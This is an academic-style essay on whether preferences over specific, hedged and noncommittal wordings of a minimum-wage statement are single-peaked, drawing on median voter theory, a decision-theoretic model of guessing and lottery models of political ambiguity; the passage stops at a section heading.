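# Whether preferences over a statement's level of commitment have a single peak, and whether the peak lies at vagueness

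## Three versions of one claim, and what the question asks

People who want to agree on a public statement usually have several wordings to choose from, and some wordings commit them to more than others. A definite proposal rules out a great deal. A sentence that almost nobody could reject rules out next to nothing. How much a statement rules out is its level of commitment, and three sentences about the minimum wage show the range:

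- S, the specific version: "The minimum wage should rise to £15 an hour by 2028."
- M, the hedged version: "The minimum wage should rise in the next few years."
- N, the noncommittal version: "Low pay is a matter government should keep under review."

S rules out a freeze, a rise that stops at £14, and a rise to £15 that arrives in 2031. M rules out the freeze but leaves the amount and the exact date open. N rules out little more than the view that the government should not concern itself with low pay. The question is whether people's rankings of such versions have a single peak, where the peak lies, and whether S can win a majority vote against M and N when most people agree with S.

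### Three ways to commit to less

A writer can lower the level of commitment by widening the content, by weakening the force, or by taking no position.

The step from S to M widens the content, which means that more policies would satisfy the sentence. Ordinary speakers would call M vaguer than S, but "vague" has two meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can mean unusually general, as "red" is more general than "scarlet", and this differs from having borderline cases. M is vague in both senses, since "the next few years" covers a long stretch of time and has a blurred end, but only the generality matters for level of commitment.

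Political scientists who study election pledges draw a similar line in a different place. *Specifika och vaga vallöften 1991–2014* (2020), a factsheet from Svenska Valforskningsprogrammet at the University of Gothenburg, counts a pledge as specific if the party has only one way to fulfil it. Its example is a promise to raise the child allowance, with no amount or date. M would probably count as specific by this test, so a finding about "specific pledges" may concern sentences like M as much as sentences like S.

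Weakening a statement's force leaves its content unchanged. "Perhaps the minimum wage should rise to £15 an hour by 2028" has the same amount and date as S, but the speaker no longer vouches for them. Van Elswyk's *Hedging in discourse* argues that a speaker who states something flatly signals knowledge of it, and that words such as "I think", "probably" and "might" replace that signal with a weaker one. This is why "I don't know, but the monstera wilted" sounds contradictory while "I don't know, but I think the monstera wilted" does not. Whether such a word hedges an answer also depends on the question under discussion. "The monstera might have wilted" is a hedged answer to someone who asks which plant wilted, but a full answer to someone who asks whether the monstera might have wilted.

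N takes no position on the minimum wage, but it does take one on whether government should monitor low pay. A person who thinks government should not do so would find N quite committal. So a statement has a level of commitment only relative to a question. For S, M and N, the question is what should happen to the minimum wage.

M makes a more general claim than S, and N drops the position on the minimum wage. All three have the same force, since each says "should" without a "perhaps". M is therefore not hedged in van Elswyk's sense, and "hedged version" is a loose label for it. An experiment that compares "will" with "might" changes the force of a claim, so its result is evidence about S and M only by analogy.

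Force and content can vary independently. Krishnarajan and Jensen (2021), in *When Is A Pledge A Pledge?*, treated the wording of the commitment, the policy content, the use of numbers and the speaker's identity as separate features of a political statement, in three experiments with around 6,000 respondents in the United States, Britain and Denmark. Respondents counted a statement as a promise if it seemed sincere and realistic, whether or not anyone could check it. S is easier to check than M because it includes a number and a date, so voters may see less difference between the two as promises than the wording suggests. This finding is about what people call a promise, not which statement they prefer.

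### Single-peaked rankings

The three versions lie on a line, or axis, in the order S, M, N, from most to least committed. A person's peak is the version they rank first. A ranking is single-peaked on this axis if it only falls as one moves away from the peak in either direction.

The idea comes from votes on quantities. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%. It would be surprising if that politician's second choice were 70% and third choice 40%. They also prove that a ranking is single-peaked exactly when it has no valley, which is an option ranked below some option on its left and some option on its right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the same condition but calls the valley a "cave". On the axis S, M, N, only M has a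 neighbour on both sides, so a ranking is single-peaked unless it puts M last.

Three options allow six rankings without ties. Four of them are single-peaked on the axis S, M, N.

| Ranking, best to worst | Peak | Single-peaked? | A person who might hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, M, N | S | Yes | Wants £15, and failing that wants some rise |
| M, S, N | M | Yes | Wants a rise without a fixed figure, but would take £15 over silence |
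| M, N, S | M | Yes | Wants a rise without a fixed figure, and thinks £15 is wrong |
| N, M, S | N | Yes | Wants no position, and minds a loose one less than a firm one |
| S, N, M | S | No | Wants a figure, or else an honest admission that there is none |
| N, S, M | N | No | Wants no position, but if there must be one, wants it exact enough to cost and debate |

The last two rankings are double-peaked, and neither is irrational. A campaigner who regards M as an empty promise has a fair reason to rank it last. The case for single-peakedness is also weaker for statements than for tax rates. A rate of 40% is a natural compromise between 20% and 70% because its effects lie between theirs. M describes a range of outcomes that includes the one in S, not a wage between those in S and N. We can find out whether people still treat M as a compromise only by asking them.

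Four of the six possible rankings are single-peaked, so a person who ordered the versions at random would produce a single-peaked ranking two times in three. A rate of 70% in a group is therefore very little evidence that its members' preferences have a single peak.

The order S, M, N comes from the meaning of the sentences, before anyone has ranked them. Researchers often look instead for an axis that fits the rankings. Elkind and colleagues count a set of rankings as single-peaked if all of them are single-peaked on at least one shared axis, and a large part of their survey concerns algorithms that search for one. Suppose everybody in a group ranks M last, some with S first and the rest with N first. A search would find the axis S, N, M, on which all these rankings are single-peaked, but none of them is single-peaked on the commitment axis S, M, N.

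A fitted axis can still show that a group's majority preferences will be free of cycles. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the economist Amartya Sen showed that cycles cannot arise if, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks last. It can be any of the three. But only an axis fixed in advance can show that the group's preferences over commitment have a single peak.

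### The Condorcet winner and the median voter

Suppose the group now votes on two versions at a time. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other in these head-to-head votes. Vlek notes in *Duncan Black*, a set of slides on the theory, that there can be at most one, since two such options would have to beat each other.

There may also be no version that a majority prefers to each of the others. If a third of the group ranks the versions S, M, N, another third M, N, S, and the last third N, S, M, then two thirds prefer S to M, two thirds prefer M to N, and two thirds prefer N to S. This cycle could not arise without the ranking N, S, M, the only one of the three that is double-peaked.

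Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, showed in 1948 that single-peaked rankings prevent this. The forum post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948* reproduces his set-up, in which a committee has an odd number n of members and the motions lie along a line on which every member's preferences are single-peaked. Black orders the members' favourite motions along this line. The median voter is the member whose favourite is in the middle, at position (n + 1)/2, and that motion beats every other in a head-to-head vote.

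If a rival lies on the S side of the median voter's peak, the median voter prefers the peak to the rival. So does everyone whose own peak lies at the same place or further towards N, because for each of them the rival is further away in the same direction. These voters number at least (n + 1)/2, which is more than half. The same argument works for a rival on the N side.

For example, if nine voters all have single-peaked rankings, four might have their peak at S, three at M and two at N. When the voters are ordered by peak, the fifth has a peak at M. Although S has the most first places, M beats it by five votes to four, because the two voters who favour N also prefer M to S. M also beats N by seven to two.

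S lies at one end of the axis, so the median voter favours S only if more than half of the voters do. The same holds for N, and M wins in every other case. So if rankings are single-peaked, a specific statement needs a majority of first places to win, while the hedged one can win with few first places, or even with a single one if the supporters of S and N are evenly split.

In a second case, every peak stays the same and only the lower places change. The two voters who favour N rank S second and M last, and the three who favour M rank S second. S then beats M by six votes to three and N by seven to two, so two double-peaked rankings out of nine have changed the winner from M to S.

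Elkind and colleagues add detail to Black's result. With an even number of voters, the middle may fall between two people, and every version from one person's peak to the other's then beats or ties each rival. With an odd number, the majority's ranking of the options is also single-peaked, so the group cannot rank M last if no voter does. A rule that elects the median voter's peak also gives voters no reason to misstate their preferences, as long as the rankings they submit must fit the known axis.

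Most voters can rank a Condorcet winner in the bottom half of their list. Mahajne and Volij (2017), in *Consensus and single-peakedness*, give an example with 29 voters and four options. One option beats the others with 15, 16 and 17 votes, yet 15 voters rank it in the bottom half. They prove that this cannot happen when rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd.

### Agreement and preference

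Everything so far concerns preference, which is a person's ranking of one statement above another. Agreement is a person's acceptance or rating of one statement judged alone. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Majority voting on restricted domains*, compare the two kinds of input and point out that propositions, unlike the alternatives in an election, do not exclude one another. A person can agree with S, M and N without contradiction, but can rank only one of them first.

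S entails M, provided that the minimum wage is now below £15 and 2028 falls within the next few years. If the wage should rise to £15 by then, it should rise. A consistent person who agrees with S must therefore agree with M, so agreement cannot fall as the claim becomes less specific. If 55 of 100 consistent people agree with S, at least 55 agree with M.

This argument assumes that people respond to both statements, but someone who is free to skip might agree with S and skip M. It also assumes that people judge the literal content, but a supporter of £15 may reject M because they hear it as an offer of a small rise instead of £15. The argument doesn't extend to N, because M does not strictly entail N. Someone could want the minimum wage to rise every year by a formula and see no need for government to review anything. N will attract nearly everyone because it is bland, but this is a prediction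 about people and doesn't follow from the argument.

The share of people who agree with each statement does not show which one people prefer. Suppose that 55 people out of 100 agree with S and 80 agree with M, and consider two of the 55. Both think £15 is right, but the first wants the figure on record and ranks S above M, while the second expects a quarrel over the number and ranks M above S. If all 55 are like the first person, S beats M whatever the remaining 45 think. If ten of them are like the second, and the remaining 45 prefer M, then M wins by 55 votes to 45, even though the agreement figures are the same.

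### Shape, place and result

The question therefore has three parts. The first is the shape of people's rankings, which depends on how many people put M last. The second is where the peaks lie, or how many people rank each of S, M and N first. The third is the head-to-head result, particularly whether S beats M and N when a majority agrees with it.

If all rankings are single-peaked, the positions of the peaks determine which version wins. If some rankings are not single-peaked, the peaks may not determine the winner, as the group of nine voters showed. An experiment that offers people only S and M can show which of them wins, but it cannot reveal a double-peaked ranking, which requires three options. No study appears to have asked people to rank three levels of commitment for one claim, so most of the evidence addresses only one part of the question.

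The answer matters in practice when machines write statements and people vote on them, as with the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for a group to rank. A language model can easily produce a wider version of any sentence. If the system selects the statement with the highest agreement, widening a statement loses no consistent supporter, and repeated widening leads towards sentences like N. A system that collects rankings can instead use a Condorcet-consistent rule, such as the Schulze rule, which always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Under such a rule, S wins if 51 of 100 people rank it first, even if all 100 agree with N.

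## Theory: trading the chance of being right against saying something

The more a statement rules out, the more ways it can be wrong. A person who cares both about being right and about taking a position may therefore prefer a statement between S and N. Philosophers have studied this trade-off in conversation, belief and guessing, and one of their models is precise enough to show where a person's peak lies and when a ranking has only one peak.

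### Grice and Levi

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) that people in conversation normally follow a set of maxims. Under the maxim of quality, speakers should not say what they believe to be false or have too little evidence for. Under the maxim of quantity, they should say as much as the conversation requires, and no more. In a discussion about the minimum wage, quality favours N and quantity favours S.

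A common way to combine the two maxims is to put quality first, so that speakers give the most informative answer they are certain of. A person with any doubt about £15 would then choose M, or N if they also had any doubt about a rise. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) object that people do not talk like this. They will name a candidate when a friend asks who will win an election, even if they are not certain, and nobody finds this odd.

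Isaac Levi, an American philosopher, held that people may accept a less certain belief because it is more informative. Olsson, in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, describes Levi's first book, *Gambling with Truth*, as the outline of a programme to rebuild the theory of knowledge on decision theory. Truth and information are the basic values in this theory, according to *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006). In the formula that Dorst and Mandelkern attribute to Levi, the value of believing an answer is the probability that it is true, minus q times the share of possible answers that it leaves open. The number q, between 0 and 1, measures boldness. Someone with q = 0 cares only about probability. As q rises, the penalty for leaving possibilities open grows, so a narrower belief can have more value than a broader one even though it is less likely to be true.

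### The value of a guess

Dorst and Mandelkern's own model concerns guesses. In their example, a student named Latif must choose between four law schools. Past applicants with the same offers chose Yale 38% of the time, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and NYU 12%. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both sensible guesses about where Latif will go, although "Yale" has a 62% chance of being wrong. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a strange guess, even though it is more likely to be true than "Yale or Harvard" (70% against 68%). Probability alone therefore cannot explain which guesses seem reasonable.

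In the model, the value of an answer depends on three quantities:

- P, the probability that the answer is true.
- Q, the share of the possible answers to the question that it excludes.
- J, the weight the person puts on informativeness, which is at least 1.

A false guess is worth nothing and a true one is worth J^Q, so the expected value of a guess is P × J^Q.

The term J^Q equals 1 for an answer that excludes nothing and approaches J as the answer excludes nearly everything. J is therefore roughly how many times as much a person values a fully specific true answer as a true answer that excludes nothing. J is named for William James, who described believing truths and avoiding errors as competing aims. If J = 1, the person gives informativeness no value, and the best answer is the one most likely to be true.

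"Yale" excludes three of the four schools, so its value is 0.38 × J^0.75. The best guess about Latif names all four schools when J is below 1.67, three when J is between 1.67 and 2.80, two when J is between 2.80 and 10.25, and only Yale when J is higher. Whatever J is, the best guess never includes one school while leaving out a likelier one, because swapping the two would raise P without changing Q. Dorst and Mandelkern call a guess with this property "filtered".

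Dorst and Mandelkern also treat J as flexible. The same person may answer one question boldly and the next cautiously, so their peak may fall at different levels of commitment on different topics. Dorst and Mandelkern accept that formulas other than P × J^Q would explain most of the same patterns, and Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, analyse the trade-off without the decision theory behind this formula. The exact thresholds below therefore matter less than the order in which the peaks appear.

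### From guesses to statements

Latif will eventually enrol somewhere, which will show which guesses were right, but no event will show what the minimum wage should be. So to apply the model to S, M and N, let P be a person's own estimate of the chance that a statement fits their view. Dorst and Mandelkern do not make this assumption. It makes most sense for people who have not fully made up their minds and who suspect that looking at the evidence for longer might turn them against £15.

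Suppose there are ten possible answers to what should happen to the minimum wage, and five of them involve a rise in the next few years. S leaves one answer open, M leaves five and N leaves all ten, so their Q values are 0.9, 0.5 and 0. Suppose also that a person gives S a 50% chance of fitting their view, M 80% and N 100%. The value of each version then depends on J.

| J | Value of S | Value of M | Value of N | Ranking |
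|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | N, M, S |
| 2 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 1.00 | M, N, S |
| 2.5 | 1.14 | 1.26 | 1.00 | M, S, N |
| 4 | 1.74 | 1.60 | 1.00 | S, M, N |

The person prefers M to N once 0.8 × J^0.5 exceeds 1, at a J of about 1.56, and prefers S to M once 0.5 × J^0.9 exceeds 0.8 × J^0.5, at about 3.24. The peak is therefore N for J below 1.56, M between 1.56 and 3.24, and S above that. The person also comes to prefer S to N at about 2.16, which swaps the second and third choices but leaves the peak at M. As J rises, the person passes through all four single-peaked rankings and never holds a double-peaked one. Levi's formula gives the same sequence for these numbers, with the peak moving to M at q = 0.4 and to S at q = 0.75.

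A supporter of £15 prefers M only if they are unsure about £15. Someone who is certain that £15 is right, and who also accepts N, gives all three versions a P of 1, so S has the highest value for any J above 1. Someone who is certain that the wage should rise, but not to £15, gives S a P of 0 and ranks M first. In the model, people with settled views give the highest rank to the most specific statement they agree with.

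### When the hedged version can come last

The person in the table never ranks M last, but this depends on the values of P and Q. Taking logarithms turns the value of a statement into a sum:

log(value) = log P + Q × log J

We can plot each version as a point, with Q on the horizontal axis and log P on the vertical axis. Whether M can come last depends on which side of the straight line between N and S it lies.

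Suppose that M lies on or above the line. M's Q is a weighted average of the Q values of S and N. (If Q is 0.9 for S, 0.5 for M and 0 for N, the weights are 5/9 for S and 4/9 for N.) M's log P is at least the average of their log P values with the same weights. For every J, M's log value is therefore at least the same weighted average of their log values. An average cannot be smaller than both of its inputs, so M cannot be strictly last.

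Now suppose that M lies below the line and N is at least as likely as S to fit the person's view. S and N then have equal values at some J of 1 or more. At that J, any average of their values equals the value they share, and M's value is lower, so M is strictly last. Therefore, M is never strictly last at J ≥ 1 if and only if its log P lies on or above the line.

The line also determines whether M can come first. If M lies below it, then at every J the value of M is less than an average of the values of S and N, so at least one of them beats M. If M lies above it, M comes first at the J where S and N are equal. So among people who differ only in J, if some could rank a hedged version last, none would rank it first.

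When N is certain to fit and excludes nothing, the test is whether P(M) is at least P(S)^(Q(M)/Q(S)). For the person in the table, the threshold is 0.5^(5/9), or about 0.68, and M passes because P(M) is 0.80.

If S has a P of 0.70 and M a P of 0.72, with everything else unchanged, M fails the test, because it excludes far less than S but is hardly more likely to be acceptable. It would need a P of about 0.82 to pass. At J = 1.5, the values are 1.01 for S, 1.00 for N and 0.88 for M. M ranks last for any J between about 1.07 and 1.93, and as J rises, the peak moves directly from N to S at about 1.49.

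A person like this could easily exist. They are fairly sure about £15, but if they are wrong, they expect it to be because minimum wages do harm, in which case they would want no rise at all. They give the four other rises that M allows a combined chance of 2%, and the five answers that M excludes a combined chance of 28%. M is not filtered, because it excludes answers that are likelier than some it includes. Dorst and Mandelkern prove that the value of filtered answers has a single peak as the answers get longer. In their model, a hedged version can come last only if it widens the claim to include answers that the person finds unlikely.

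### A test with coloured balls

Some people break this rule in practice. Quillien, Bramley and Lucas, in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, showed participants boxes of 12 coloured balls and asked them to rate filtered guesses about which colour would come out. For a box with nine balls of one colour and one each of three others, the average rating was high for the guess that named only the common colour and for the guess that named all four, and lower for the guesses in between. Quillien and colleagues prove that P × J^Q cannot produce such a dip for filtered guesses.

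The dip appeared in the ratings of individual participants as well as in the average. This matters because the average can dip in the middle even when no individual's ratings do, if some people like short guesses and others like long ones. However, at a J of about 1.47, the formula gives the four guesses for this box values within 1% of each other, so a small influence from outside the model could give the middle ones the lowest ratings.

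### Whether endorsing resembles guessing

The model gives a false guess a value of zero, but a person who endorses a bad proposal may help to bring it about. If the model adds a penalty for endorsing a statement that does not fit, equal to the gain from endorsing an empty one, M overtakes N at a J of 2.25 instead of 1.56, and S overtakes M at about 4.8 instead of 3.24. The peaks still appear in the same order, but moving away from N takes a stronger taste for informativeness.

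For people who reject any rise, the formula gives both S and M a value of zero, so it doesn't determine which they rank second. In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, Skipper raises the possibility that a specific false guess is better than a vague false one. If opponents of a rise feel this way about statements, they will rank the versions N, S, M, which is double-peaked. If they instead object more to a wrong statement the more it commits them to, they will rank them N, M, S.

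A defender of the model can point out that endorsing a statement is a kind of assertion. Dorst and Mandelkern argue that the basic rule of assertion is to say your best guess. If they are right, the same trade-off applies to endorsing as to guessing. But they also distinguish having a guess from announcing it. If someone threatened to punch you for any mistake, you would sensibly keep quiet even if you had a guess.

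The best-fitting J also depends on the task. When participants rated ready-made guesses about the balls, the J that best fitted the group was 1, and about half of them simply followed probability. When another 64 participants composed their own guesses, the best-fitting J was 3.01. Voting on statements that someone else wrote is closer to the rating task, and at J = 1 no statement ranks above N. This is only a hint, since ranking three policy statements differs from rating guesses about balls.

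### Statements as signals

People also care about how others will interpret a statement. A supporter of £15 who chooses M to avoid a quarrel may have no doubt about the figure, in which case the formula can't explain the choice. Another supporter may insist on S because an audience that expects speakers to follow the maxim of quantity will take M as a sign that the speaker doesn't back anything stronger.

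One reply is to reinterpret P as the chance that a person could stand by the statement in public, and J as including the value of making their position known. This keeps the formula but makes it hard to test, because almost any ranking fits some choice of P and J.

Quillien and colleagues offer a different account, in which a guess is good if it would give a listener beliefs close to the speaker's own. A listener who hears "red or green" takes red and green to be equally likely, and both to be likelier than the other colours. "Any colour" is a poor guess for a box with nine red balls, since it suggests that all the colours are equally common. If a box has five red balls, three green, three yellow and one blue, "red or green" is misleading about yellow. Quillien (2025) reports in *Experimenting With Guesses* that people mostly named one colour or three for boxes with these proportions. Across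 all the composed guesses, this account fitted the group better than P × J^Q did, although P × J^Q was the best fit for more individuals, 27 against 15.

By the same reasoning, a person who leans towards £15 would mislead others by choosing N, which suggests no leaning, or M, which suggests that they like a small rise as much as a large one. An account that includes signals therefore gives people a reason to avoid N, but it also allows M to come last even when M is filtered.

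### Measuring what a text excludes

Q is easy to calculate for a box with four colours, but nobody has a complete list of the possible answers to what should happen to the minimum wage, and the choice of list can change the result. Suppose the question is only whether the wage should rise in the next few years, with yes and no as the possible answers. S and M both exclude "no", and the £15 is irrelevant to this question, so both have a Q of 0.5. M is more likely to fit, so S cannot be the peak at any J.

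The length of the list also matters. Skipper points out that a person with J = 4 is indifferent between guessing "heads" and "heads or tails" for a coin. With the same J, it is best to name four of the six numbers for the roll of a die. The same J can therefore correspond to different attitudes to risk when the lists differ in length, so the best-fitting value for four colours does not carry over to a question with ten answers.

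To estimate Q, researchers could fix a list of policies in advance and ask people which of them each statement allows. A rough estimate is enough to test for a single peak. If P is 0.5 for S, 0.8 for M and 1 for N, M stays on or above the line as long as it excludes at least about a third as many answers as S. A researcher who can't tell whether M excludes 40% or 60% of the possible policies can still work out that, under the model, the person being modelled will not rank M last.

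## Theory: when a specific statement beats a vaguer one in a majority vote

In the guessing model, M is a cautious choice because a wider claim is more likely to fit a person's view. Political scientists usually treat vagueness as a gamble instead, because someone will eventually turn "a rise in the next few years" into a figure, and a person who votes for M does not know which figure.

### A vague position as a lottery

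Zeckhauser (1969) asked in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* what happens to majority voting when people can vote for lotteries over the options as well as the options themselves. Shepsle (1972) applied the idea to elections in *The Strategy of Ambiguity*. A precise candidate stands at one point on a line of policies, and a vague candidate is a probability distribution over several points. Callander and Wilson (2008) point out in *Context-dependent voting and political ambiguity* that economists would now call this risk rather than ambiguity, because voters know the probabilities.

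Each voter has an ideal point on the line and loses utility as the policy moves away from it. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A lottery's mean is the weighted average of the outcomes themselves, so an even lottery over £13 and £15 has a mean of £14.

Risk attitude is a voter's preference between a lottery and its mean. A risk-averse voter would rather have £14 for certain than an even lottery over £13 and £15, a risk-acceptant voter would rather have the lottery, and a risk-neutral voter is indifferent. The attitude depends on how the voter's loss grows with distance from their ideal point. If the loss is the square of the distance, each further step away adds more loss than the last, so the voter is risk-averse. If the loss is the square root of the distance, each further step adds less, so the voter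 is risk-acceptant for lotteries over outcomes on the same side of the ideal point. Economists call utility concave in the first case and convex in the second, though Page (1976), in *The Theory of Political Ambiguity*, uses the two words the other way round.

### Why no lottery beats the median position

Suppose an odd number of voters have concave utility functions of the same shape, each symmetric around the voter's own ideal point. Let m be the median ideal point. In a majority vote between a precise position at m and a lottery with mean μ, the lottery cannot win. The proof has two steps.

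1. Since utility is concave, every voter likes μ for certain at least as much as the lottery.
2. If μ equals m, every voter therefore likes m at least as much as the lottery. If μ differs from m, a majority prefers m to μ by Black's median argument, since concave utility has a single peak.

This majority also likes μ at least as much as the lottery, so it prefers m to the lottery. The proof would also work without symmetry, for example if some voters minded a wage that is too low more than one that is too high, because concave utility still falls all the way from a voter's ideal point to μ.

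The result can fail if utility is not concave. Suppose three voters with ideal points at 0, 0.5 and 1 choose between the precise position 0.5 and an even lottery over 0 and 1. The table gives each voter's expected loss.

| Ideal point | Squared loss: precise position | Squared loss: lottery | Square-root loss: precise position | Square-root loss: lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
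| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

With squared loss, the precise position wins by three votes to none. The lottery wins by two votes to one with square-root loss, because the voters at 0 and 1 then find a policy half the line away almost as bad as one at the far end. They therefore prefer an even chance of their own ideal to a certain compromise. If loss equals distance, these two voters are indifferent, and the middle voter decides the vote in favor of the precise position.

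The voter at 0.5 votes against the lottery in every case, an exception that Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) stress in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*. A voter whose ideal point is the precise position already gets the best possible outcome from it, so the lottery can only be worse, even for someone who likes risk. Therefore, if more than half of the voters have their ideal point at S, no lottery can beat S.

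### Intense preferences and cycles

Zeckhauser's own example uses three entertainments rather than policies on a line. The 101 Club has fifty football fans, fifty ballet fans and one lover of musical comedy, and must choose one entertainment for everybody. The musical beats football by 51 votes to 50, because the ballet fans slightly prefer it, and it beats ballet by the same margin. This makes it the Condorcet winner. But the football and ballet fans find it almost as bad as their last choice, so an even lottery over football and ballet would beat it by 100 votes to one.

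With three voters, Zeckhauser gives an exact condition for when no lottery beats the middle option. One voter likes the left option best and the right one least, another has the reverse order, and the third likes the middle option best. The first two voters each score the middle option from 0 (as bad as their worst) to 100 (as good as their best). If their scores add up to more than 100, no lottery beats the middle option. With scores of 70 and 60, for example, the left voter will vote for a lottery only if it gives the left option at least a 70% chance, and the right voter only if it gives the right option at least a 60% chance, and no lottery can do both. With scores of 40 and 20, any lottery between left and right that gives the left option a chance between 40% and 80% wins two votes.

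A lottery that beats the middle option can itself be beaten. If the musical lover prefers football to ballet, football beats the football-ballet lottery by 51 votes to 50. Since the lottery beats the musical and the musical beats football, majority preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's preferences over the three entertainments have a single peak. Asako (2019), in *Strategic Ambiguity with Probabilistic Voting*, proves the general result for three policies and three groups of voters, none of them a majority. The middle policy is the Condorcet winner among all policies and lotteries if utility is concave or linear, but there is no Condorcet winner if utility is convex. According to Aragones and Postlewaite (1999), in *Ambiguity in Election Games*, Peter Fishburn showed in 1972 that for any set of policies, only a precise policy can be the Condorcet winner when every lottery is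 allowed to compete.

M can still win a vote among S, M and N, because the positions that could beat it may not be on the ballot. For example, if S specifies £15 and most people would prefer £14 to M, M can beat both S and N as long as nobody has drafted a statement specifying £14.

### When the specific statement is not at the median

The proof concerns a precise position at the median, and a specific statement may lie elsewhere. For squared loss, there is a simple way to find the winner. Banks and Duggan (2006), in *A Social Choice Lemma on Voting Over Lotteries*, prove that a majority prefers one lottery to another exactly when the median voter does. (Their result also covers policies with several dimensions, provided that some policy is undefeated.)

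On a line, the reason is short. A voter with ideal point v has an expected squared loss of

(v − μ)² + σ²

from a lottery with mean μ and variance σ², where the variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. When we compare two lotteries, the v² terms cancel. The difference in loss then changes at a constant rate as v moves along the line, so it can change sign only once. If the median voter prefers one lottery, everyone on at least one side of that voter prefers it too, and together they are a majority.

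A precise position is a lottery with no variance, so a statement at s beats a vaguer one with mean μ and variance σ² when (m − s)² < (m − μ)² + σ², where m is the median. The specific statement can therefore win even if it is further from the median than the vague one's mean, provided that σ² is larger than the difference between the two squared distances.

To apply this to S and M, suppose the minimum wage is £11. Of 100 people, 40 want it to stay there, 20 want £14 and 40 want £15. Suppose also that people agree with any figure within £1 of their ideal, so 60 agree with S. The median voter's ideal is £14, and their loss from S is 1.

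If people think M is equally likely to mean £12, £13, £14, £15 or £16, its mean is £14 and its variance is 2. The median voter then loses an average of 2 from M and 1 from S, so S wins by 60 votes to 40. If people instead think £13, £14 and £15 are the only possible figures, and equally likely, the variance falls to two thirds. The 20 people who want £14 switch to M, which wins by 60 votes to 40, although nobody has changed their mind about the minimum wage and 60 people still agree with S. With square-root loss, M would win even with all five figures possible, because those 20 people would lose an average of 0.97 from M and 1 from S.

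M can also come last under the same arithmetic. Suppose that adopting N would leave the wage at £11. Someone who wants £13 then loses 4 from S and 4 from N. If M could lead to any of the five equally likely figures, they lose 3 from it and rank it first. But if they think M will lead to either £12 or £16, with even chances, the variance is 4 and they lose 5, so they rank M last. In this model, a ranking can have two peaks when a person's ideal lies between the clear outcomes of S and N and they find M too risky.

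### Reasons to prefer vagueness without liking risk

Conevska and Mutlu describe concave utility as the dominant assumption in models of voting, but it is open to doubt. Berinsky and Lewis (2007) estimated that American voters are less risk-averse than squared loss implies. Asako quotes the economist Martin Osborne's discomfort with the idea that extremists are very sensitive to differences between moderates. Under squared loss, a voter at 0 would care 19 times as much about a move from 0.9 to 1 as about a move from 0 to 0.1. Asako also cites Kamada and Kojima's suggestion that utility may be concave on economic questions and convex on moral or religious ones. If so, a vague statement has a better chance against a precise one on abortion than on the minimum wage.

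Some specific proposals do not lie on a line. Aragones and Postlewaite imagine three equally large cities, one of which will become the capital. Each city's residents want their own city chosen and are almost indifferent between the other two. A candidate committed to one city loses to a candidate who might choose either of the others. Voters who support the uncommitted candidate need not like risk, because no city is the average of two others and so they are not choosing a lottery over its mean. A statement that names one site for a new hospital could lose to "the county needs a new hospital" in the same way.

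Callander and Wilson show that even voters with squared loss can prefer vagueness if they judge each candidate partly by comparison with the other. In one version of their model, a candidate at distance d from the voter, facing a rival at distance r, gets a bonus of r/(r + d) − 1/2, and the rival gets an equal and opposite bonus. Suppose that a voter wants £14, one candidate promises £15, and the other is equally likely to deliver £14 or £16. The expected squared losses are 1 and 2, which favours the precise candidate. But the vague candidate gets a comparison bonus of 1/2 for delivering £14 and a penalty of only 1/6 for delivering £16. This averages to a bonus of 1/6 for the vague candidate and a penalty of 1/6 for the precise one. The voter therefore prefers the vague candidate if the comparison carries more than three times the weight of the direct loss. The weight has to be this heavy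 here because the vague candidate's two outcomes are far apart.

People may also read a vague position in their own favour. In *Projection Effects and Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition* (Jensen 2007), voters who like a candidate expect the part of a vague range closest to their own view. A vague candidate whom a small group likes and nobody dislikes can then beat the median position, even though every voter is risk-averse. In the example with three voters and squared loss, the voters at 0 and 1 would both choose the lottery if each believed it had more than a 75% chance of landing on their own end.

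Page doubted that wishful reading would help on balance, since people who dislike a candidate may expect the worst part of the range. When a statement has no named author, people have less reason to read it in either way. Wishful reading could still help M against S among people who want £14, but it could not make anyone whose ideal is exactly £15 prefer M.

### Where a statement is unlike a lottery

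The lottery model fits a group statement best when somebody will act on it. If a citizens' assembly adopts M and a minister then has to choose a figure, the assembly's members have good reason to think about which figure the minister will choose. But when people on a discussion platform adopt M and nobody carries it out, no figure is drawn. Someone who wants £14 will never face a wage of £16 because of M, so the variance in the formula measures a risk that does not exist. That person may still care about what M signals about the group, or about whether M expresses their own view, in which case the guessing model applies.

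Even when someone will act on a statement, people may not have definite probabilities in mind. According to Jensen, Page objected that candidates do not express vague positions in a form voters could easily perceive as objective probabilities. This problem is serious for S and M because the winner in the wage example depended entirely on whether people thought M could mean £12 or £16.

The person who fills in the details may also know more than the voters. Asako describes a model by Kartik, Van Weelden and Wolton in which voters are unsure of their own ideal policy and the winning politician learns more after the election. Voters who share the politician's aims then prefer a vague promise, because it leaves room to use the new information. For example, a risk-averse voter might think that the best wage is equally likely to be £13 or £15. This voter has an expected squared loss of 2 from S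 but still prefers M if a trusted commission will find out which figure is right and adopt it, because M then gives no loss.

N fits the lottery model worst, since it does not name a range of wages. Page's alternative, the emphasis allocation theory, describes N better. It holds that politicians are vague to shift attention from matters that divide people to goals that nearly everyone shares, such as peace and prosperity. N likewise shifts attention from the wage itself to keeping low pay under review. People's preference between S and N would then depend on how much they want the group to address the disagreement, and their attitude to risk would matter little.

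### From agreement to a majority of votes

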